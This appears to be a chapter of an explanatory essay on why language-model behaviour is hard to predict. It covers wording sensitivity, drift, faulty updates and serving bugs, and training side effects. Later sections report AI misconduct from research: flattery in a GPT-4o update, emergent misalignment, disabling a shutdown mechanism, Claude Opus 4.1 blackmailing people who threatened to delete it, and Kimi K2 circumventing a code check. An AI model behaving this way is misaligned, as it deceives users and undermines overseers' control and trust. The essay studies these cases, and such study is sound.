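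spread = highest accuracy over equivalent prompts − lowest accuracy over equivalent prompts

Suppose the shoe shop tests its chatbot on five questions, each in a plain wording (A), a chatty wording (B) and a long, formal wording (C).

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund period | right | right | wrong |
| Delivery cost | right | wrong | right |
| Changing a size | right | right | wrong |
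| Gift cards | wrong | right | wrong |
| Opening hours | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The spread is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. If the shop had tested only A and B, the spread would have been zero, even though the answers about delivery and gift cards changed. Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure for agents, which is the accuracy on reworded instructions divided by the accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. If A is the original, C scores 0.5 and B scores 1, so this measure doesn't reflect those two changes either.

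Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of the prompt, such as colons, spaces, capital letters, and whether options were labeled with letters or numerals, and left the wording unchanged. They tested language models of the time on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each task and one or five worked examples in each prompt. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap they highlight was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In a task that sorted passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model was systematically choosing wrong labels when the colons were present.

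The effect of a particular format change was hard to predict. The researchers looked at formats in threes, each one small change away from the one before. If accuracy varied smoothly, it would often rise twice or fall twice in a row. It did so about 33% of the time, the rate expected if the three accuracies came in random order. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another.

The size of the spread was much easier to find. For a task with 320 possible formats and 2,500 test questions, the search method could estimate the spread to within 2 points after trying 5% of the combinations of format and question.

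### Rigid marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity came from the way researchers marked the answers. A marking program that looks for one exact phrase will fail a correct answer that uses a synonym. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options instead of letting it write an answer. These probabilities can shift with the format even if the model would have written the right answer every time. Sclar and colleagues had mostly compared probabilities.

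Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and no random sampling. They marked the answers in the usual rigid way, then had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

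Marking may not explain the whole 76-point gap, because Hua and colleagues tested newer models that were all trained to follow instructions, unlike most of the models in the 2023 experiments. Marking still matters for larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared the English and Spanish scores of open models with 70 to 120 billion weights, and the gap between the languages shrank when the marking allowed for several phrasings of each answer option.

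To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same all 12 times. The researchers take this as further evidence that templates hardly matter. That is fair for average accuracy, but the template can still matter to someone who needs one correct answer, because the verdict on the other 27% of questions changed at least once. On a benchmark of very hard science questions, it changed for 48%.

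### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured both things at once. They reworded the questions, used software to discard any version that seemed to change the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models at temperature zero. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1, so all are now some way behind the best.

Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points when questions were reworded, but up to 23% of questions got a different verdict, and up to 47% had conflicting verdicts among their versions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, rather than between right and wrong. On a set of difficult factual questions, the verdict on GPT-3.5's answer to the original wording differed from its most common verdict for 22% of questions. But it answered only 9% of the originals correctly,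 and its most common verdict was "correct" for only 7% of questions, so at most 16% can have gained or lost a correct answer. Some of the instability in OpenAI's models may also come from the nondeterminism that remains at temperature zero.

On one benchmark of school mathematics problems, rewording lowered the average scores of all 13 models, by between 3 and 6 points. The models may have seen the published wording in training, or some of the new versions may have been flawed, since human checkers disagreed with 2% to 8% of the software's decisions about whether a rewording kept the original meaning. Either way, a developer who had tested only the published wording would have overestimated the scores on the reworded problems.

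Rates of unwanted behaviour can be fairly stable too. *PersistBench* (2026) measures how often models bring stored memories about a user into conversations where they don't belong. After rewording, the rate went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. The larger change is only four of the 50 test cases and could easily be chance. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded questions and found no statistically reliable change in how often they prioritised the subject they were protecting.

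### Right every time

The best models of late 2026 still fail on simple questions, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, and a model passes only if it answers each of the four correctly on all four attempts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

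The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right.

Those errors were concentrated in a few families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been scattered evenly by chance, it would have passed about 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16), but it passed 92.4%. This clustering makes the errors easier to forecast, because a developer who sees the model fail on one question has good reason to expect errors on others in the same family.

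Humanity's First Exam doesn't isolate the effect of wording. It combines repeats of a question with variants of it, and a picture with different objects in it is really a new question. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam is harder for models than a random selection of easy questions would be. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. Google says in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

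### Inputs chosen to cause failure

All these tests use questions that an ordinary person might ask. Some people instead search for inputs that make a model fail, for instance by getting past its safeguards. Researchers call these adversarial inputs. Sclar and colleagues point out that this search has the same core technical task as their own, finding the prompt that gives the worst result.

Good results on typical inputs are weak evidence of how a model will behave on adversarial ones. Suppose a developer correctly estimates that a model misbehaves on one typical request in a million. Most customers will never see it happen. But attackers don't choose requests at random, and one who finds a request that works can send it repeatedly and share it with others. The estimate therefore doesn't predict how often the model will misbehave for attackers.

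*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that evidence of reliability cannot replace a separate argument about security. It also distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. A tester who wants to find faults should look for strange inputs, but one who wants to know how often customers will get a wrong answer needs inputs like the ones customers send, even if these reveal fewer new faults.

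### What a sample of wordings can predict

No developer can list every wording of a question. If each word in a 20-word question has one synonym, the question has more than a million versions (2 to the power of 20), not counting those with typing errors or irrelevant remarks.

The developer doesn't need the full list to forecast a rate. Suppose the shoe shop takes a random sample of 400 real messages about refunds, and the chatbot answers 380 of them correctly. The success rate is then 95%, give or take about 2 points, so the shop can expect around 50 wrong answers to the next 1,000 such messages, as long as customers go on writing in much the same way. The forecast already accounts for sensitivity to wording, because the sample contains the customers' own wordings. A test made up of the developer's own tidy questions would be a worse guide, both because customers word their questions differently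 and because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Performance on the worst wording is harder to forecast than average performance. Sclar and colleagues calculated that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would widen the spread between the best and worst formats by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks. Adding formats can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged, so a small sample probably underestimates it.

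Input sensitivity limits forecasts of single answers much more than forecasts of rates. The shop knows that about one message in 20 will get a wrong answer, but not which ones. Asking a model to pick out the risky wordings may not help much. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but cannot judge which will work best.

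Once a message arrives, the shop can check how the chatbot handles it instead of relying on the average rate. Software can reword the message several times, send every version to the chatbot, and pass the conversation to an employee if the answers disagree. Faghih and colleagues found that a similar method, in which a model rewords the question for itself, recovered some of the correct answers that a single wording missed. The shop would pay for several answers instead of one, and the check would not catch an error that the chatbot makes under every wording.

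## Retraining, updates and changing data

The shoe shop can expect about 50 wrong answers per 1,000 refund messages only while the chatbot and its customers stay much the same. If the number rises to 90 over the summer, there are at least four possible causes, though customers will say in every case that the chatbot has got worse. The developer may have released new weights. Someone may have changed the system prompt or a setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. The software that runs the model may have developed a fault. Or the chatbot may be unchanged, and customers may have started asking harder questions.

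The engineer can narrow this down if she has kept a set of old questions and a record of how well the chatbot answered them. If it answers them as well as before, customers are probably asking different questions now. If it does worse, she can change the other conditions back one at a time, as she did with the wrong refund period. Faults in the serving software are harder to catch this way, because they may affect only some requests on some machines.

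### Learning from conversations

Most deployed language models can't pick up bad habits from the people they talk to, although users may suspect that they do, because their weights don't change between releases. Even praise from a user doesn't change the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. One obstacle to continuous learning is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material overwrites what the model learned before. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* still described learning from deployment as something current models lack.

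A chatbot can still seem to learn, because earlier messages in a conversation are part of the input for the next answer. A memory feature has a similar effect by storing notes about the user and adding them to later inputs, but this effect disappears if the user deletes the notes. Companies can also collect feedback from conversations and use it to train the next version.

Cursor has greatly shortened this cycle. It retrains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with users and can produce a new version about every five hours. The weights still don't change during a conversation, but someone who works with Composer all day might use two or three versions. Few other language models fit official descriptions of AI as systems that keep learning in use.

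### Data drift and concept drift

Even if nobody touches the chatbot, its error rate can change because the world around it does. Let x be an input and y the right answer to it. P(x) describes how often each kind of input arrives, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer when the input is x. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, define two kinds of change between training and use:

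data drift: P(x) changes, P(y|x) stays the same

concept drift: P(y|x) changes, P(x) stays the same

Both can happen together. Not everyone uses the terms this way. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), most definitions count any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) as concept drift. A company that reports "concept drift" may therefore mean only that its customers have changed.

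As an example of data drift, suppose the chatbot correctly answers 98% of ordinary refund questions but only 80% of questions about returning a gift. In November, one question in ten is about a gift, and overall accuracy is 96.2% (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80). In January, half of them are, and accuracy falls to 89%, even though the chatbot is no worse at either kind of question. Rates of misbehaviour can also vary within one deployment because the mix of inputs changes.

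*Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) illustrates concept drift with student loans. A bank approves young applicants whatever their credit rating, then starts to reject those with low ratings. A model trained on the bank's old decisions will still predict approval for a young applicant with a low rating, which would have been correct before the change but is now wrong.

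A developer can detect data drift from the inputs alone, but detecting concept drift also requires somebody to supply some up-to-date right answers, which takes time. Pham and colleagues considered an existing detection method that needed experts to label 5% of the data on average, and sometimes all of it. Their own method regularly retrains a second model on a small sample of recent cases, at most about 1% of the data, and raises an alarm when the two models start to disagree more often. On data from the telecoms company Ericsson, its alarms were 57.1% more precise than the older method's, and it used 99% fewer labels.

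People who aren't AI developers are often best placed to foresee drift. The shop's staff know that gift returns come after Christmas, and the bank's managers know about the new lending policy before it takes effect.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

To isolate the effect of new weights, researchers can give two versions of a model the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, in this way. In the most striking result, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime in March but only 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

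Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that never did would score zero. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. In most cases, neither version carried out the divisions. The March version would list the possible factors and then answer without checking them. They concluded that GPT-4's usual guess had changed and that the test gave no evidence of a lost ability.

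Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. In their detailed results, the March version was right about roughly 70% of the composites, which seems to contradict the reply. This is probably because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that recognised only those, and guessed "prime" for everything else, would score about 84% on the mixed set, almost exactly the March version's score. The revised test therefore fits the reply better than it first appears to, although the March version was still more useful on such a mixture.

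The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. The instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but made practically no difference to the June version's.

A programming test shows more clearly the difference between a change in habit and a change in ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With those marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but the update would have broken any customer software that needed bare code. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a changed habit can hurt users as much as a lost ability.

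Random variation accounts for only a small part of such changes. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of a set of opinion questions changed between the March and June versions. When the researchers ran the same version twice, the answers differed for 2.8% of questions with the March version and 7.0% with the June version.

Customers can avoid sudden changes of this kind by choosing a dated version of a model. OpenAI already allowed this in 2023, though according to Narayanan and Kapoor it kept each version available for only a few months. A dated version doesn't protect customers from faults in the provider's servers or from gradual changes in the questions their own users ask.

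### A flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the new version as overly flattering or agreeable. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

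The update involved new post-training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and gives each signal a weight in the total. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used more recent data and made changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

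The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, but none of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor safeguard against flattery because it relied partly on users' ratings, which were also part of what the update rewarded. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed their impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

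OpenAI staff monitored early use and user feedback after the release, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. The return of more balanced answers is good evidence that the update caused the problem. OpenAI was less sure which parts of the update mattered most, and the rollback couldn't show this because it reversed all of them at once.

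Tracing a change in behaviour to an update doesn't show whether the developers could have foreseen the change. OpenAI chose everything that went into this update and knew exactly when it was released, but the result still surprised the company.

Better preparation could probably have made the effect much less surprising. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and it is easy to see why users might rate agreeable answers highly. Nobody could have calculated from the list of changes how flattering the new model would be, but testing the old and new versions on conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea would probably have revealed the difference before launch. OpenAI remarked that it cannot predict every issue, which is true in general but does little to excuse missing this one.

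Data drift made the mistake more serious. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its work. Flattery does more harm when someone asks whether to leave a marriage than when someone wants help with a spreadsheet.

### Faults in the serving software

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced them to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models.

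One fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and the share affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

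A second fault, caused by a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To save time, Anthropic's software used a quick approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. For certain batch sizes, the compiler bug made this method return completely wrong results, so the most probable token could be excluded. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and it also hid this bug. They removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

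Anthropic's usual checks, which included benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases to small groups, missed all this. One reason is that a model can often recover from an isolated mistake. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect. Suppose a fault reaches 0.8% of requests and spoils half of those answers. On a test with 1,000 questions, of which the model normally gets 90% right, the score would fall by 0.4 points on average, while chance alone typically moves it by about one point. A fault affecting 16% of requests would be easy to see, but only if the test ran on the same servers customers were using. Anthropic now says it will run such tests continuously on its live systems.

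Users therefore noticed first, but their early complaints looked much like ordinary feedback. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Specific examples from users helped the engineers separate the faults. For the compiler bug, they wrote a short program that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct ones on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the TPU software. The bug was hard to isolate because its appearance depended on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

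These were software faults of the kind that also occur at banks and airlines, and even a perfect understanding of Claude's weights would not have helped anyone predict them. To a customer, though, the AI itself would have looked unpredictable.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints rose again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the agent "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed records of 6,852 sessions and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away.

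Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes in the product around the model. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which is strong evidence that the weights were not the cause. Because the changes began on different dates and affected different groups of users, together they looked like a general decline.

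On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons, because some users had complained of long waits. The company expected from its own tests that answers would be slightly worse and much faster, but it misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. It restored the old default on 7 April.

On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter. The line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When complaints continued, engineers took lines out of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the line on 20 April.

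A drop of this size is easy to miss on a test of a few hundred questions, where chance can produce a similar difference. More questions reduce that noise, but they help only if the test includes the kind of task the change harms.

The remaining change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic wanted to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn, so the agent continued without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, many employees were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week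 to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Anthropic later repeated the code review with two of its models, this time including the other code needed to understand the change. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the bug, but Opus 4.7, released three weeks after the bug, found it. The bug was therefore predictable from the code alone, though in March Anthropic's customers did not yet have the model that found it.

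## Habits that training produced and developers did not foresee

Some surprising behaviour remains after a developer has repeated a question many times, tried other wordings, and checked that nobody has changed the model or the software around it. Anthropic ended the problems with Claude Code by undoing or repairing three changes. Repairs of that kind don't remove a habit that is in the model's weights, though an instruction in the system prompt may suppress it. Once somebody has noticed such a habit, its rate is often easy to forecast, but that doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the habit before training.

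### OpenAI's goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI's staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise did not seem alarming, because no test score had dropped and one mention of a "little goblin" is harmless.

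GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more, and the staff looked again. This time they found that most goblins came from users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response, compared with all other responses, were therefore

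(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent. The prompt itself explains part of this. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games, so the ratio alone doesn't show that training was responsible.

The training records provided better evidence. The staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. OpenAI had wanted to reward playful writing and had not intended to reward mentions of goblins.

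OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion. The company thinks later training spread the habit, because OpenAI reuses some of a model's answers as training examples. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so some of the examples did too, and training on them made the model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused.

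In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the staff found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to keep creatures out of its responses.

The explanation is convincing, though OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to measure how much of the habit the reward caused. Apparently nobody at the company had thought to count mentions of goblins before GPT-5.1. A few months later, anyone who had searched GPT-5.5's training examples could have predicted that it would mention goblins too.

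### Accidental lessons in post-training data

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behavior, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. A model can also learn from other features that distinguish a dataset, including its vocabulary and layout. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) collects examples of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

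The researchers found such cases with a search program called SURF. Its user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting someone who is right. One language model writes hundreds of requests with various combinations of features (formal wording, a question about cars, and so on), and another scores the answers. The program then concentrates on the features that led to the worst answers. When it searched for needless refusals, all 75 requests it returned were real failures for four of the seven models, but only 1% were for Opus 4.5. The program kept the requests most likely to fail, so these aren't failure rates in everyday use.

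To rule out unlucky samples or wording as the cause of the failures, the researchers took the 45 worst requests from each search, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 answers to every version. In most of the searches, the models still failed tens of percent of the time, and rewording lowered the rate only slightly.

Companies rarely publish their post-training data, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose post-training data has all been released by its developer, the research institute Ai2. Tülu 3 tended to produce unrequested code when a request used formal words such as "elucidate". That word appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. It had overgeneralized from just 220 of its 940,000 training prompts, which taught it that Ai2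 had made Tülu 3.

In another case, a habit learned by accident made Tülu 3 worse at arithmetic. Many questions in one of its mathematics training datasets were written in LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, and 65% of the dataset's answers used a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to that tool, so it makes up the tool's output. The model had learned to associate LaTeX with the tool, so when the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, its use of the imaginary tool rose by 50% and its accuracy fell.

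The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the training data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts were questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with example answers that correctly denied he had. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims as well, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These false denials became less common when the researchers trained new versions with fewer such prompts, and also when they added questions about real inventions with correct answers. All versions still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

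Developers can fix a habit whose cause they can identify, which Murray and colleagues find reassuring. But their tracing method starts from a failure that somebody has already found. They also traced habits only to worked examples, and they warn that it is still hard to predict how large an effect will be after later reinforcement learning.

### Insecure code and wider misconduct

In February 2025, researchers reported a much more worrying habit, which they named emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*.

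Researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not warn the user about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. But it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It recommended that AI enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice to people who had asked for ordinary help.

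The researchers measured this by asking eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and having another model score the answers for harm. The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

The researchers ran control experiments to narrow down the cause. Training on similar requests with secure code did not produce the effect, so coding practice alone was not the cause. Training on the same insecure code did not lead to similar misconduct either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad malice, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. The researchers suspect that the effect depends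 on the intention the answers seem to reveal, because secretly adding a security hole to a stranger's program looks malicious, while supplying one on request does not.

The 20% figure is a poor guide to any other setting. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the study, one referee pointed out that on another set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3% of the time. The researchers replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on those questions, and that the exact figure matters little because it varies with the model and the question. That is fair if the aim is to show that the effect exists, but a developer who wants to know the rate for a new model would have to measure it again.

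The same referee doubted that anyone would train a commercial model on insecure code. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described two cases closer to normal practice. In one, Anthropic researchers used a realistic training process in which a Claude model could cheat on some coding tasks. As it learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. In the other, Anthropic had built internal models that answer every request, however harmful, to test for dangerous abilities. These models also had some malicious tendencies that the company had not intended.

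### Whether experts had expected it

People who have heard a result often feel that they would have predicted it, so the best evidence comes from asking them before they know. Before publishing, Evans's team asked people whether they could predict the outcome, without revealing that it already had the result, and those people did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up project by other researchers, says the experts' responses showed that the effect was "highly unexpected". Evans calls this a "little survey" and gave 80,000 Hours no figures. The survey is good evidence that the result was not common knowledge, but it can't show that no expert would have guessed it. Evans also knows of no theory that predicted this kind of generalisation.

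The referees at Nature already knew the result when they gave their opinions. One called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humanity "very surprising". In the first round, the referee with the doubts about practice called the effect unexpected and asked for an explanation. In the second, that referee argued that it wasn't surprising, because a 2024 study had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. The referee reasoned that if narrow training could disturb that direction, its effects should reach well beyond the training topic.

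The researchers objected that refusal was a different matter, and their controls support this, since the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing harmful requests. But even if the referee was right about the mechanism, the 2024 study was available for months before emergent misalignment became public. The surveyed researchers could have drawn the same conclusion from it but apparently did not.

### Explanations and what they predict

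Researchers have since learned a good deal about why emergent misalignment happens. Betley and colleagues describe follow-up work in which researchers looked inside the models and found features associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened these features, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other teams could increase or reduce misconduct by adding or subtracting such internal patterns, which is good evidence that the patterns help cause it.

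Evans suggests a possible reason. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and the helpful assistant is one more character. Hardly any text describes a character who sabotages Python programs but is otherwise kind and honest. A generally malicious character fits the training examples just as well and is far more common. Evans says this is not a full explanation.

The idea that a model infers a whole character from a few traits has led to some successful predictions. One was that a terrible person's harmless traits might be enough for a model to take on that person's character. Evans's group tested this by training a model on about 90 innocuous facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, without mentioning his name or politics. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through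 Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an account of a related experiment, in which a model learned the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that it was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the bad Terminator's goals.

But the group was surprised again during this work. It had trained a model to answer with bird names that were common in the 19th century but have since fallen out of use. After about 200 examples, the model began to behave as if it lived in that century. When asked for a recent invention, it might name the electric telegraph. Evans told 80,000 Hours that they found this by accident and don't yet understand why it happens with only some models. So the people who knew most about emergent misalignment did not foresee a closely related case. The idea of a character makes the result easy to understand afterwards, but developers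 can't use it to predict which models will show it.

### Alarming conduct with innocent causes

A plausible explanation of a model's behaviour can be wrong, particularly when the behaviour is frightening. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent cause. The post calls for "model forensics", the investigation of why a model did something harmful. It distinguishes misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against what the user wants, from a mistake, where the system causes harm without realising.

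In one of the ten cases, models solving mathematics problems switched off a mechanism that was about to shut them down. They had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, disappeared when researchers told them which instruction took priority. In another case, when people threatened to delete Claude Opus 4.1, it blackmailed them in 86% of trials. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Someone who took the first result as proof of a strong drive to survive would have predicted a rate far above 18% in the second test.

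The cause matters for prediction because a developer who thinks a model was confused will expect clearer instructions to solve the problem, while one who thinks it acted deliberately will expect it to look for a way around them. The paper tests explanations by working out what each one predicts under changed conditions. In one example, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, was asked to make a small change to some software. An automatic check blocked the change because the existing code was full of errors. The model was supposed to fix all the errors, but in 13% of runs it found a way around the check, sometimes after remarking that the repairs would be a lot of work.

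The model used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, which is what we would expect if the amount of work was the reason. It never advised someone else to leave the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review after a workaround, though a model that knew it was cheating might have. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong because the model may have recognised the test.

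Developers may not have foreseen a behaviour even if its cause is harmless. Knowing the cause does make similar behaviour easier to forecast, provided that the explanation has passed tests like these and does not rest only on the model's own account. The confession from Crane's coding agent had passed no such tests.

### Warning signs and missed checks

A sceptic might say these cases show that developers did not check carefully enough, not that AI is unpredictable. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fits that description well, because OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk and the company had no launch test for it.

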